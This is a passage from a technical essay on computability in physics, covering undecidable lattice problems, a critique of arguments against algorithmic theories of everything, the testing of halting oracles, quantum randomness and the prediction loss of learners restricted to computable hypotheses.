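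An infinite lattice would be a more serious problem if someone could put it into its ground state. In the models of Cubitt and colleagues, whether a particle is in its additional state depends on whether the machine halts. Measuring one particle in the ground state of the infinite lattice would therefore reveal whether the machine halts, and a series of such lattices could be used like the alien black box. But by the third law of thermodynamics, no finite process can cool a system exactly to its ground state. Influences also spread through these lattices at a limited speed, apart from effects that become negligible with distance. If the lattice starts in a computable state, a program can therefore predict a local measurement at any finite time by simulating a large enough finite region. The lattice could reveal halting answers only if its starting state already contained them, just as a starting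 state can contain the digits of an incomputable speed.

### An argument that no algorithmic theory can be complete

In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) conclude that a complete theory of physics cannot be entirely algorithmic. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity, which would explain how space and time arise, as a formal system with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules of proof. They require this system to be consistent, to express arithmetic and to account for every physical phenomenon.

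Faizal and colleagues then apply three results from logic. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems imply that the theory cannot prove every truth it can state, or its own consistency. Tarski's theorem implies that it cannot define truth for its own language. Chaitin's version of incompleteness limits how much a theory can prove about complexity. They infer that a complete theory needs an additional "truth predicate", which certifies truths that no program could list. They regard undecidable properties such as the spectral gap as evidence that this predicate operates in nature. They also argue that our universe cannot be a simulation, because a simulation follows an algorithm.

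Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that they confuse what a theory can prove with what a process can do. His example is the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid is alive or dead and its next state depends only on its present state and the number of its living neighbours. No program can determine, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle down, even though a program can calculate each new generation by counting every cell's living neighbours and applying the rule.

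This objection is correct, and arithmetic is a simpler example. Gödel's theorem applies to the theory of addition and multiplication, yet both operations are computable. A theory with basic arithmetic can prove every true statement about what a machine does in a given finite time, by writing out the steps. Only claims such as "this machine never halts" can be true but unprovable. If the laws and starting state are computable, the theory can therefore prove every prediction about a finite stretch of readings. In that sense, it can account for every phenomenon without proving every truth.

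Faizal and colleagues also misread Chaitin's theorem. It shows that a theory cannot prove that any particular string's complexity exceeds a certain limit. They take it to mean that the theory cannot decide any sentence that is complex enough. But if n is a number with a million random digits, the sentence "n = n" is highly complex and easy to prove.

Faizal and colleagues argue that every truth has an explanation, so truths without an algorithmic proof must have a non-algorithmic explanation. But if a machine made of gears never stops, the explanation is the arrangement of the gears and the laws of mechanics, which together determine every later position. There may be no finite proof that the machine never stops, but the gears keep turning without an additional truth predicate. The argument against simulation also assumes its conclusion, because Faizal and colleagues define the truth predicate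 as something no program can capture and then state that the universe is produced by a theory that contains it.

They also cite the philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose, who claimed that human mathematicians can see truths that no algorithm can prove. But people can recognise a Gödel sentence as true only if they know that the axioms are consistent. A program can also prove that if the axioms are consistent, the sentence is true.

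Other published responses do not repair the argument. *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything* (Khan, 2026) endorses the argument and proposes that non-algorithmic understanding belongs to nature and not only to human minds, but it does not defend the step from unprovable truths to incomputable processes. *The Meta-Theory of Everything* (Smith and Stocks, 2026) accepts the undecidability results but considers an appeal to non-algorithmic understanding closer to "theology or poetry" than to physics.

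*Undecidability in Spacetime Geometry via the AdS/CFT Correspondence* (Mir, Marino and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by some of the same physicists, uses a conjectured equivalence between certain quantum theories without gravity and theories of gravity in a space with one more dimension. They argue that a gapped lattice corresponds to one geometry and a gapless lattice to another, so no program can determine in every case which geometry emerges. The argument requires the lattice to behave like a relativistic field theory at large scales. Even if it does, the undecidable question still concerns the gap of an infinite lattice.

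To show that a law is incomputable, one would need a process whose state at some finite time depends on the answers to undecidable questions. Redden points out that nobody has shown such a process to be physically possible. He attributes this to the Church–Turing thesis, but the original thesis does not restrict what matter can do. His reply shows that we cannot infer incomputable laws from undecidable questions, but it does not show that the laws are computable.

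## Whether any observation could show that nature is incomputable

The theorems leave open whether physical laws are computable. Experiments cannot settle this by finding readings that no program can produce, because a program can store any finite string, print it and then print zeros for ever. Every laboratory record is therefore the beginning of some computable sequence, and also of uncountably many incomputable ones. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2006) asks in a footnote how anyone could observe an incomputable result, given that people can only check a finite part of any output.

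Limited precision adds to the difficulty. A length known to within a billionth of a metre could be any of infinitely many computable or incomputable numbers, and the narrower interval given by a better instrument still contains both kinds. Costa (2013), in *Incomputability at the foundations of physics*, treats each observation as a fraction with a fixed number of binary places. He describes incomputable laws that agree with a computable law for far longer than anyone has been observing.

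Repeated failures of prediction would not settle the matter either. Uranus kept departing from every orbit astronomers calculated for it because, as Costa recounts, they did not know about Neptune. Once they accounted for Neptune, the usual methods of calculation worked.

However, no finite record proves that energy is always conserved either. Physicists still have excellent evidence for this law, which they get by comparing it with alternatives. A finite record might likewise favour an incomputable hypothesis over the computable ones, even though it could never rule them all out.

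### Testing a halting oracle

Suppose someone offers a sealed box that outputs either "halts" or "never halts" for any program. If the answer is "halts", a tester can run the program, and if it stops, the answer was right. If it is still running after a year, she has learned little, because it may stop later. If the answer is "never halts", running the program can only show that the answer is wrong, so she needs a proof to confirm it. For example, the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational shows that a program searching for a fraction whose square is exactly 2 will never stop.

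She can use the box to find such proofs. Suppose the box indicates that a program M never halts. She writes a second program that searches all possible proofs from the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds one showing that M never halts. If the box answers "halts" for this second program, she asks about a version that stops only if the proof's binary text begins with 0. The answer gives her the first bit of a proof, and she gets the others in the same way. A proof of 3,000 characters takes about 24,000 questions, and an ordinary computer can then check it almost instantly.

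But Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some programs never halt even though the axioms do not prove it. A faulty box could answer "halts" for one of these. If the tester asked whether the program halts within a million steps, or any other number of steps, the box could correctly answer "no" every time. She would become suspicious, but neither running the program nor any proof from the axioms would ever expose the error.

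With Chaitin's constant, the tester could answer the same questions using far fewer bits, because its first n binary digits determine which programs of up to n bits halt. Suppose the constant begins 0.011, so it lies between 3/8 and 4/8. The tester runs all programs side by side and adds 2^-k to a total whenever a program of k bits halts. If one program of two bits and one of three bits halt, the total is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8. Any other program of up to three bits would add at least 1/8 if it halted, bringing the total to at least 4/8. The constant is less than 4/8, so no other program of up to three bits will ever halt.

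If the digits she was given are too small, the total will eventually exceed what they allow, but if they are too large, she will wait forever. Even with the right digits, the wait grows faster than any computable function of n.

### How much confidence the tests could give

Another program could work out everything the tester can check by running programs and searching for proofs, using the same methods. A box with a very fast computer inside would therefore pass every test she can complete. Harder tests would require a faster computer, and at some point she might reasonably doubt that one could fit in the box. Her conclusion would be about how much computing the box can do, and it would depend on what she believes about the physics of computers.

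Evidence would also build up slowly for an idealised judge who already knew all the right answers. As with the aliens' box in Dai's story, a short program can recover the first million answers from twenty bits. A million correct answers therefore favour a true oracle over all the computable hypotheses together by at most about a million times a fixed factor. Doubling the number of answers only roughly doubles this limit. Digits of Chaitin's constant are much stronger evidence, since each correct digit roughly doubles the odds, but much harder to check.

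Someone who gives the oracle a small positive probability could come to believe in it on such evidence, unlike a learner that gives it zero.

The logician Martin Davis was the best-known critic of hypercomputation, the study of machines that would compute what no Turing machine can. According to a message on a logicians' mailing list, his essay *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (Davis, 2004) quotes another logician, Dana Scott, as arguing that nobody could verify such a machine from finitely many finite measurements. A later essay, *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, also argues that a designer would first need something incomputable to put into the machine.

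Scott's argument would also rule out trusting an adding machine, since nobody can test one on every pair of numbers. People trust adding machines because they know how they work. A sealed box deserves much less trust than a machine whose operation follows from a well-tested physical theory. If such a theory implied that some device solves the halting problem, and the device also passed every test that people could carry out, it would be reasonable to believe the device solves it. Davis's second objection still applies, because the theory itself would have to contain something incomputable.

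Potgieter makes a different criticism, that such machines would have a halting problem of their own. He reports that Toby Ord and Tien Kieu accept this but do not think it makes the machines less valuable. That seems right, since ordinary computers are useful even though they have an unsolvable halting problem.

### Measurable numbers and computable numbers

The physicists Robert Geroch and James Hartle, in *Computability and Physical Theories* (1986), considered what it would be like to test a theory that predicts an incomputable number. They call a number measurable if a finite set of instructions would let a technician, starting from unprepared materials, obtain a fraction within any requested error of it. For instance, the technician could measure π by cutting a metal disc on a lathe and dividing its circumference by its diameter.

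The materials have to be unprepared because otherwise every number would be measurable. Someone could cut two rods so that their lengths had any ratio. Geroch and Hartle therefore count the ratio of the proton's mass to the electron's as measurable, but not the ratio of the Earth's mass to the Moon's, which depends on how the two bodies happened to form. The requirement separates numbers set by physical laws from those set by initial conditions.

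Every computable number is measurable, because the technician can follow instructions to build a computer and run a program. Geroch and Hartle suggest that the measurable numbers specified by familiar theories are also computable. Some measurable numbers are not specified by any theory. For example, quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and electrons, does not specify the strength of the electric force, which must be found by experiment, so the theory gives no definite number whose computability anyone could investigate.

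Now suppose that a theory predicts that some measurement will give

K = Σ α(n) 3^-n,

where α(n) is 1 if the n-th program halts and 0 if it doesn't. K is incomputable, but the prediction is perfectly definite and physicists could test it. To calculate K more precisely they would have to settle more halting questions, and some of these would require new ideas. Geroch and Hartle conclude that the work of getting predictions out of the theory would never become routine. They consider this "merely an inconvenience", and Hartle's later summary in *Essays* (2018) agrees that physics would not change much.

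At realistic precision there might be no inconvenience. The terms after the n-th add up to at most half of 3^-n, so the answers to 12 halting questions are enough to predict K to within a millionth, and 25 answers are enough for a trillionth. The first 25 programs on any natural list are very short, and mathematicians could probably settle all of them. A measurement that then agreed with the theory to within a trillionth would be impressive evidence for it, but a rival theory with the 25 answers written into it would fit equally well. Physicists would normally prefer a theory that explains the number to one that has the answers written in, but that preference is not an observation.

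The most promising way for evidence to support an incomputable law is through a theory that physicists have good reasons to believe and that also predicts an incomputable number. Geroch and Hartle thought quantum gravity might become such a theory.

In one approach, physicists calculate a quantity by averaging over all possible four-dimensional spaces. To make the average precise, they can build each space from n points joined into the four-dimensional counterparts of triangles, then let n grow. For a given n, a program can list every way of joining the points. But to count each space only once, it must also determine whether two of these constructions have the same topology (roughly, whether one could be stretched into the other), which no program can do in every case.

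For any single n there are only finitely many constructions, so some program has the right list written into it. But no program can produce the list for every n by sorting the spaces in this way. Geroch and Hartle point out that this does not prove the averages incomputable, since another method of calculation might work. They give an example of a number that looks incomputable but isn't. Let L(n) be the number of steps the n-th program takes before it halts, and add up 3^-n/L(n) over all programs that halt. No program can find every L(n). But if a program is still running after a thousand steps, its term is less than a thousandth of 3^-n, so anyone can calculate the sum as precisely as they like by running enough programs for long enough.

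Even if the averages formed an incomputable sequence, they might also converge to a computable limit. Physicists might decide to count duplicate spaces separately, which would remove the problem, or the correct theory of quantum gravity might not involve such a sum. The example therefore shows only how an incomputable prediction could arise in a serious theory.

### Experiments as oracles

If some physical quantity had the digits of Chaitin's constant, a computer could use measurements of it to answer halting questions. In *Limits to measurement in experiments governed by algorithms*, Beggs, Costa and Tucker (2009) study how quickly a computer could extract such digits from an idealised experiment in Newtonian mechanics.

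An object of unknown mass μ sits at rest, and the computer fires a particle of known mass m at it with speed u. After the collision the particle moves with speed

u (m − μ)/(m + μ).

If m is smaller than μ, the particle bounces back, and if m is larger, it carries on forwards. A detector one metre away on each side registers which way it went, and the computer finds the binary digits of μ one at a time by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it.

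The closer m is to μ, the more slowly the particle moves away. Suppose both masses are about half a kilogram and the particle arrives at one metre per second. If they differ by 2^-20 kilograms, the particle takes about 2^20 seconds, or twelve days, to reach a detector. If they differ by 2^-30 kilograms, it takes 34 years. Each further binary digit of precision doubles the time, so sixty digits would take longer than the age of the universe.

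For some masses, no program can work out in advance how long to wait after the collision. This happens when the digits of μ contain runs of 0s or 1s whose lengths grow faster than any computable function. A mass with a long run of 0s after its first few digits is extremely close to the fraction that those first digits form, so a particle with that mass will move away very slowly after the collision. There are uncountably many such masses, but Beggs and colleagues prove that a mass picked uniformly at random is measurable with probability one.

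They also consider a more realistic case, in which the computer can set m only to within a fixed error. Chance then partly determines which way the particle goes, so the computer has to estimate μ from the proportion of particles that bounce back. In their analysis, each further binary digit takes about four times as many collisions, just as each further digit of a coin's bias takes about four times as many tosses. If the bias were Chaitin's constant, finding the first twenty binary digits would take roughly a trillion tosses.

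Beggs and colleagues found that standard ways of measuring distance, electrical resistance and temperature also take exponentially more time as the number of digits grows, and they conjecture that this holds in every realistic physical theory. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) reports that it holds in each system they have analysed, and that manufacturing some of the equipment would require infinite precision. If the conjecture is true, then in any practical time an experimenter could measure only a few digits of an incomputable quantity in nature.

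Even a thousand such digits would not show that the laws are incomputable. By Geroch and Hartle's standard, an object with an unusual mass is a prepared material, and its digits are facts about the object. The digits of a constant of nature would be more significant, but only if physicists had a theory that predicted them.

### Quantum randomness

Some physicists argue that quantum experiments already produce incomputable results. If the outcomes are truly random, this is correct with probability one, for the same reason that almost every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses is incomputable. Another example is Brownian motion, the jittering of a pollen grain in water. Potgieter reports Willem Fouché's theorem that in the standard mathematical model, with probability one, the grain's position is incomputable at every computable moment after it starts. In both cases a computable measure gives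 the probabilities, so the correct hypothesis is available to a learner restricted to computable hypotheses.

Calude and Svozil argue in *Quantum randomness and value indefiniteness* (2006) that certain sequences of quantum outcomes cannot be computable. The usual argument shows only that computable sequences have probability zero. Abbott, Calude and colleagues develop the claim into a proof for a particular experiment in *Strong Kochen-Specker Theorem and Incomputability of Quantum Randomness* (2012).

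The experiment uses particles whose spin along any direction can be +1, 0 or −1. The experimenter prepares each particle with spin 0 along one axis and measures its spin along a perpendicular axis. According to quantum theory, the result is +1 or −1, each with probability one half. Recording these as 1 and 0 gives a string of bits.

The proof strengthens a theorem that Simon Kochen and Ernst Specker published in 1967. They showed that yes-or-no measurements on such particles can't all have predetermined answers if each predetermined answer must stay the same whichever compatible measurements an experimenter makes alongside it. Abbott and colleagues identify particular measurements that have no predetermined answer, including the ones in this experiment. The result holds for any angle between the two axes from 60 to 120 degrees, so the alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

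Suppose a program could generate the whole infinite sequence of bits. It would predict every outcome correctly, and Abbott and colleagues assume that outcomes predictable in this way were determined in advance. Their theorem shows that these outcomes were not determined in advance, so no such program exists. The same reasoning shows that the sequence is bi-immune, meaning that no program can produce correct values for infinitely many of its places. *A New Quantum Random Number Generator Certified by Value Indefiniteness* (2020) states a similar result for a later device.

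The proof has four assumptions:

- Each measurement has a single, definite result, which the many-worlds interpretation denies.
- Predetermined answers do not depend on what else the experimenter measures, which the pilot-wave theory denies.
- Preparing a particle in a certain state determines the answer to the measurement that asks whether it is in that state.
- If some program gives every outcome correctly, the outcomes were determined in advance.

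The fourth assumption is the most doubtful. A fair coin tossed forever could land heads every time, although the probability of this is zero. A very simple program would then give every toss correctly, even though nothing had determined the tosses in advance. *On the unpredictability of individual quantum measurement outcomes* (2014) describes an unpredictable experiment that can produce both computable and incomputable sequences, so unpredictability alone does not make a sequence incomputable.

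No experiment could distinguish "certainly incomputable" from "incomputable with probability one", because the difference concerns infinite sequences. It also makes no difference to a learner that predicts probabilities, because the quantum prediction for each bit is one half whichever claim is true.

### Deterministic models of quantum correlations

In *Non-signaling deterministic models for non-local correlations have to be uncomputable*, Bendersky, Senno and colleagues (2016) show that if a hidden program, rather than chance, determined every quantum outcome, it would violate the principle that nobody can send messages faster than light.

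Their argument concerns experiments of a kind proposed by the physicist John Bell. Alice and Bob are far apart, and each has a box. In every round, each of them puts in a bit and gets a bit out. They succeed if their outputs are equal, unless both inputs are 1, in which case the outputs must differ. If the inputs are random and each box's output depends only on its own input and on instructions prepared beforehand, they can succeed in at most 75 per cent of rounds on average. Quantum boxes succeed in about 85 per cent. So in a deterministic model, at least one box's output must sometimes depend on the other box's input.

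This hidden influence doesn't necessarily let Alice send Bob a message. If Bob doesn't know the rule that produces his outputs, they look random to him. But if a program produces them, he can try to learn the rule. Suppose Bob has the box whose output depends on Alice's input in infinitely many rounds, and he knows a limit on the program's running time. Alice and Bob then mix two kinds of rounds.

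In learning rounds, Alice and Bob use inputs agreed in advance. Bob goes through the list of all programs that run within the time limit and picks the first that fits his outputs so far. In signalling rounds, Alice uses one bit of her message as her input. Bob uses his chosen program to find an input, if one exists, for which his output would reveal her bit. After finitely many mistakes he settles on a program that is correct from then on, and he can read the message. If the boxes are far enough apart, the message reaches him before light could.

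Alice and Bob need a shared schedule of learning rounds and signalling rounds. If the schedule were simple, such as learning in odd rounds and signalling in even ones, the boxes could follow one rule in odd rounds and another in even ones, and Bob would learn the wrong rule. Bendersky and colleagues therefore use a schedule that a program can generate but that no program within the boxes' time limit can predict well enough to profit from betting on it, so Alice and Bob do not need a source of true randomness.

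The time limit is necessary because no method can learn every computable function. Bendersky and colleagues defend it by citing a physical bound on how fast a system of a given mass can compute, about 5 × 10^50 steps per second for one kilogram. A limit on the program's memory would also work. The argument also assumes that the outcomes are deterministic, that the boxes would still produce correlations beyond Bell's limit when their inputs follow the schedule, and that faster-than-light messages are impossible.

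This cannot serve as a direct laboratory test for incomputability, because Bob never knows when he has found the right program and there is no limit on how many rounds he may need. If he failed to read a message after a trillion rounds, he might not have reached the right program yet.

The theorem rules out deterministic models that are computable within a known limit and prevent signalling. It doesn't rule out a computable measure, because quantum theory treats the outcomes as random and its probabilities do not let Alice send a message. Bendersky and colleagues point out that pilot-wave theory also avoids the conflict, although it is deterministic, because it takes the particles' starting positions to be random and unknowable.

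*An All-Or-Nothing Flavor to the Church-Turing Hypothesis* (2017) reaches a related conclusion without assuming determinism. Its argument requires that Alice and Bob choose their inputs from independent sequences that no program can compress, which are therefore incomputable, and that the boxes do not allow signalling. For some quantum systems, the outputs are then incomputable even for a program that can read the inputs.

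### Chaos and noise

A chaotic system can be computable, though it may look incomputable because it is hard to forecast. *The physical Church thesis and the sensitivity to initial conditions* (Dowek, 2023) gives a simple example. A point on the line from 0 to 1 moves from x to 2x if x is at most 1/2, and to 2 − 2x otherwise. A small error in its position doubles at each step. To know the position to within 0.001 after 50 steps, a forecaster needs the starting position to within about 10^-18, which on a line one metre long is about a thousandth of the width of a proton.

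A program can easily calculate the weather once it has the atmosphere's starting state to sufficient accuracy. Forecasters fail because no instrument can measure that state accurately enough. Poor weather forecasts are therefore no evidence that the atmosphere is incomputable.

Dowek also considers the case where a position is only what an instrument can record. If the instrument records three decimal places, a point recorded at 0.000 may next appear at 0.000 or 0.001. The recorded motion is then no longer deterministic, but a finite table lists every possible next reading, so a program can still determine which sequences of readings are possible.

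The state that a system approaches after infinite time can be incomputable, as can its long-run averages, such as how often it visits some region. Mark Braverman, Cristóbal Rojas and colleagues proved that adding a little random noise to a system can make incomputable long-run statistics computable, so an experimenter who recorded these visits over a very long time might still not observe incomputability.

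Suppose, for example, that noise gives a particle one chance in a thousand at each step of jumping to a place picked uniformly at random, and that the particle otherwise follows a computable rule. After each jump its earlier history no longer matters. The chance of going 14,000 steps without a jump is less than one in a million, so a program can find the long-run frequency of visits to a region to within a millionth by working out what happens in the first 14,000 steps after a jump. Even if the particle imitates a Turing machine, as Moore's does, the program can ignore whatever the machine would do after that. With less noise the program has to follow more steps, but the long-run frequency can depend on whether a machine ever halts only if there is no noise.

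## How much predictive accuracy a learner loses by using only computable hypotheses

If a continuous theory allows masses, speeds and starting positions to be any real numbers, almost all the possible values are incomputable. A learner of Solomonoff's type has no hypothesis with those exact values, and the constant regret bound does not cover a predictor that uses them. The learner's extra loss relative to that predictor depends on how quickly the readings reveal new digits of the value. The loss is a few bits over a million tosses for a coin's bias, but one bit per reading for some chaotic systems.

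### A coin with an incomputable bias

Suppose a coin lands heads with an incomputable probability θ. The mixture then lacks the true hypothesis, but it contains Laplace's rule of succession, which gives heads a probability of (k+1)/(n+2) after n tosses with k heads.

To find the probability that the rule gives to a whole string, we multiply its successive predictions. The heads contribute the numerators 1, 2, ..., k and the tails contribute 1, 2, ..., n−k, while the denominators run from 2 to n+1. The order of the tosses makes no difference, and the product is

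k!(n−k)!/(n+1)! = 1/((n+1)·C(n,k)),

where C(n,k) is the number of strings of n tosses with exactly k heads. For heads, tails, heads, the rule gives 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, which matches 1/(4 × 3).

A coin that lands heads with probability θ gives the same probability to each of the C(n,k) strings of n tosses with k heads. These probabilities sum to at most 1, so each is at most 1/C(n,k). Laplace's rule gives each of these strings probability 1/((n+1)C(n,k)), which is at least 1/(n+1) of its true probability. The rule's regret is therefore at most log₂(n+1) bits for any θ and any sequence of tosses, or 19.93 bits for a million tosses.

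The expected regret is smaller. If θ is close to one half, the number of heads in a million tosses has a standard deviation of about 500, which makes it about as uncertain as a choice among 2,066 equally likely values. Laplace's rule spreads its probability evenly over all 1,000,001 possible values, so the expected regret is the base-2 logarithm of 1,000,001/2,066, or about 8.9 bits.

The mixture also loses a fixed number of bits because Laplace's rule is only one of its members. If the rule has weight 2^-100, the mixture loses at most 120 bits more over a million tosses than someone who knew θ exactly. If the coin is nearly fair, that person would lose about a million bits.

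Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, applies this argument to any computable average over a continuous family of hypotheses. Solomonoff's predictor does as well as the average, up to a constant, even if the true parameter is incomputable. If the parameter is computable, the predictor eventually does better, because its regret stops growing while the average's regret usually keeps growing.

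Laplace's rule is an average of this kind, because it comes from giving all biases between 0 and 1 the same prior density. Under that prior, the bias is incomputable with probability one, yet the predictions are simple fractions. So a statistician who was certain that θ was incomputable, but had no idea which number it was, would still make computable predictions.

### Why so few digits matter

After n tosses, the observed frequency of heads determines θ only to within about 1/√n. For a nearly fair coin and a million tosses, the standard error is 0.0005, so the digits of θ far beyond the third decimal place have almost no effect on the data. Rounding θ to the nearest multiple of 1/1024 adds, on average, less than 0.7 bits to the total log loss over the million tosses. A program that contains the rounded value needs roughly ten extra bits for its digits. The sum of its length and log loss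 is therefore close to that of Laplace's rule, which estimates the same digits from the tosses.

In general, n tosses can distinguish about √n different biases, and it takes ½ log n bits to single out one of them. The expected regret therefore grows by one bit each time the number of tosses quadruples, reaching about 14 bits after a billion tosses.

Statisticians call an estimator superefficient at any value of θ where it beats the usual limit on accuracy. An estimator that always returns 1/2, for example, is superefficient when θ is 1/2, because it has no error there. *Superefficiency from the Vantage Point of Computability* (2008) proves that no computable estimator is superefficient at an incomputable value. If θ is incomputable and the distribution of a computable estimator's errors approaches a bell curve whose width shrinks like 1/√n, that curve is at least as wide as the observed frequency's.

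This applies even to Chaitin's constant, which a program can approximate from below. Suppose a program uses its t-th lower bound for the constant as the probability of heads at toss t. This is a computable hypothesis, and under it the long-run frequency of heads equals the constant with probability one. But the lower bounds approach the constant more slowly than any computable rate, so counting heads eventually gives better estimates. Someone with a halting oracle could calculate the constant instead of counting heads, and would save about nine bits in a million tosses.

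### Systems that reveal a digit at every step

The doubling map is a simple chaotic system in which a number x between 0 and 1 doubles at each step and loses its whole-number part. An instrument records 0 if x is below one half and 1 otherwise. Doubling a number moves its binary digits one place to the left, so the readings are the binary digits of the starting value, in order. If x starts at 5/8, which is 0.101 in binary, it moves to 1/4, then 1/2, then 0, and the readings are 1, 0, 1, 0.

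If the starting value is picked uniformly at random, the readings are fair coin tosses, and no predictor, even an incomputable one, can do better on average than giving each outcome probability 1/2. For any measure ν, the average of ν(x)/2^-n over the 2^n equally likely strings x of n readings is the sum of all the ν(x), which is 1. The chance that ν leads the fair-coin measure by at least k bits after n readings, meaning that it gives the observed string at least 2^k times as much probability, is therefore at most 2^-k. For a lead of ten bits, the chance is less than one in a thousand.

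A rival with the true starting value written into it would lose nothing, so the learner would fall behind it by about one bit per reading. But each starting value needs a different rival, and nobody could pick the right one in advance. In the terms of Ebtekar and colleagues, the rival's program holds n bits of information about the data. The learner falls behind because it lacks the starting value, and if that value was picked at random, adding incomputable hypotheses to the mixture would not help.

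Some incomputable starting values produce readings that are easier to predict than coin tosses. If the value's digits are those of Chaitin's constant with each one repeated, a simple program predicts every second reading. If its j-th digit shows whether program j halts, the learner loses only about twenty bits on the first million readings, plus a constant, as it did on the answers of the aliens' box. Every computable predictor does about as badly as guessing by coin toss only if no program can compress the digits by more than a constant. Almost all starting values meet this condition, which is stronger than incomputability.

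Other chaotic systems reveal digits at different rates. If small errors double every ten steps, a forecaster needs about one more binary digit of the starting value to predict ten steps further, and a learner that does not know the value typically loses up to a tenth of a bit per step. If errors triple at each step, the forecaster needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58, more binary digits per step, although a yes-or-no reading can reveal at most one.

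Without chaos, the loss is far smaller. For example, a wheel might start with its pointer at the top and turn by a fraction α of a full turn each second, while an instrument records which half of the circle the pointer is in. The reading at time t changes only when α passes a multiple of 1/(2t), and there are 2t such multiples from 0 up to 1. The first n readings therefore divide the possible values of α into fewer than n² intervals, and every α in an interval gives the same readings. A program can list the possible sequences of readings and give them equal probabilities. For a million readings, it loses less than 40 bits even if α is incomputable, because an error in α causes an error in the pointer's position that grows only in proportion to time.

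### Programs without a grid

Some people object that a program cannot handle real numbers, so it has to replace continuous space and time with a grid. Solomonoff's prior would then favour coarse grids when they are simpler to specify than fine ones, and it would give a continuous law no probability.

The objection is right about some programs, such as one that simulates a planet's orbit on a fixed grid of time steps, each a thousandth of a second long. But another program can calculate a bound on the error that its time step causes, and keep halving the step until the error is small enough for the next reading. Each calculation uses a grid, but no particular grid is part of the hypothesis. The program's predictions match those of the continuous law to any requested accuracy.

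If the second program is 20 bits longer, the first program's higher prior weight adds at most about 20 bits to the learner's loss once the readings are precise enough to separate the two. The prior also favors coarse grids only weakly, because 10^-35 takes only slightly more space to write than 10^-3.

An instrument with a perfectly sharp threshold would be a problem, because a function with a jump is incomputable. But real instruments have some noise, so the probability of a reading changes continuously with the quantity measured, and a program can compute that probability.

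A short program can describe a coin with an unknown real-valued bias θ without any grid, even though θ has infinitely many digits. The machine that defines Solomonoff's best-known prior can read fair coin tosses, and a program can use some of them as the binary digits of θ, drawing each digit only when it needs it. To simulate a toss of the biased coin, the program generates a second random number digit by digit, stops at the first place where the two numbers differ, and prints 1 if the second is smaller. This takes two digits per toss on average, and a million tosses typically use only about the first 21 digits of θ. The bias is incomputable with probability one, and the printed strings have exactly the probabilities given by Laplace's rule.

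### Which uncountable classes a mixture can predict

The coins, the wheels and the doubling maps each form an uncountable class, with one member for every value of a real number. One predictor works well for all the coins and another for all the wheels, but none works well for all the doubling maps with known starting values. *On Finding Predictors for Arbitrary Families of Processes* (Ryabko, 2009) gives a condition that explains the difference. It uses a quantity c(n), which is found by taking the highest probability that any member of the class gives to each string of n readings, then adding these probabilities over all the strings. For two coin tosses, a coin that always lands heads gives two heads a probability of 1, and a coin that always lands tails gives two tails a probability of 1. The highest probability any coin gives to each of the two mixed strings is 1/4, so c(2) is 1 + 1 +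 1/4 + 1/4 = 2.5.

Dividing each of these highest probabilities by c(n) gives a probability distribution over strings. Its loss exceeds that of any member of the class by at most log c(n) bits.

| Class | c(n) | Largest extra loss in a million readings |
|---|---|---|
| Coins with any bias | about √(πn/2) | 10.3 bits |
| Wheels with any speed | less than n² | less than 40 bits |
| Doubling maps with any starting value | 2^n | 1,000,000 bits |

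Ryabko proves that if c(n) grows more slowly than exponentially, there is a single predictor whose expected extra loss per reading shrinks to zero for every member of the class. Exponential growth does not guarantee this.

Stationary processes, whose probabilities do not depend on when the observer starts recording, are one of the largest classes for which such a predictor exists. *Universal time-series forecasting with mixture predictors* (Ryabko, 2020) describes one that mixes simpler predictors, one for each k. Each uses only the last k readings and applies Laplace's rule to whatever followed the same k readings in the past. The mixture is computable, so Solomonoff's predictor does at least as well, up to a constant. An apparatus in a steady state is therefore predictable in this average sense, however many incomputable constants govern it, though there is no general guarantee of how soon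 the predictions become accurate.

The same 2009 paper proves that if any predictor works for a class, then some mixture of countably many members of the class also works. For example, a mixture of coins with rational biases predicts the flips of a coin with any bias. Ryabko (2016), in *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors*, extends the theorem to classes where even the best predictor's average error does not approach zero. The later book adds a bound for finite data. For every class and every predictor, there is a mixture of countably many members whose expected loss on n observations from any member exceeds the predictor's by at most 8 log n bits plus much smaller terms.

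These theorems show that a countable class need not be too small for a world of real numbers. They do not justify restricting the class to computable measures, because the members of Ryabko's mixtures may be incomputable. For example, if a class contains only the sequence of digits of Chaitin's constant, the mixture with that single member predicts the sequence perfectly, while no computable predictor does better than random guessing. Hutter's condition for Solomonoff's predictor to work is that some computable predictor has an average extra loss that shrinks to zero.

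Ryabko also finds that mixtures can fail when the data come from outside the class and its members serve only as predictors to compare against. For some uncountable classes, a predictor exists whose average regret against every member vanishes, but every mixture of the members, even with a continuous prior, has regret that grows in proportion to n. This cannot happen with a countable class such as the computable measures, because each member's weight in the mixture limits the regret against that member. Ryabko recommends choosing a class large enough to include the true source, even if the best possible error is then above zero. This advice is useless if the class is expanded to include all measures, because the best predictor then gives every reading a probability of one half.

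All of these guarantees concern the next reading. Predicting the whole infinite future is much harder. If a coin has bias θ, its long-run frequency of heads is θ with probability one. Coins with different biases therefore have different long-run frequencies, and no probability distribution can give positive probability to each of uncountably many mutually exclusive outcomes. So for almost every coin, any learner gives the true long-run frequency probability zero, even if its predictions for the next toss converge to θ.

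### Regularities that the learner cannot use or express

When an incomputable number has a definite description that a more powerful learner could use, the learner loses accuracy because it uses only computable hypotheses, and not just because of ignorance. A doubling map that starts at Chaitin's constant is an example, since it gives the same readings as the digit-emitting object.

The regularity can also lie in the probabilities. Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 3/4 when the next binary digit of Chaitin's constant is 1, and with probability 1/4 when it is 0. Someone who could calculate the digits would lose about 0.81 bits per toss on average. A computable predictor can do no better in the long run than treat the coin as fair, which loses one bit per toss, so the restriction to computable hypotheses adds about 0.19 bits of loss per toss. More data would not help, because no program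 can detect a pattern in the digits.

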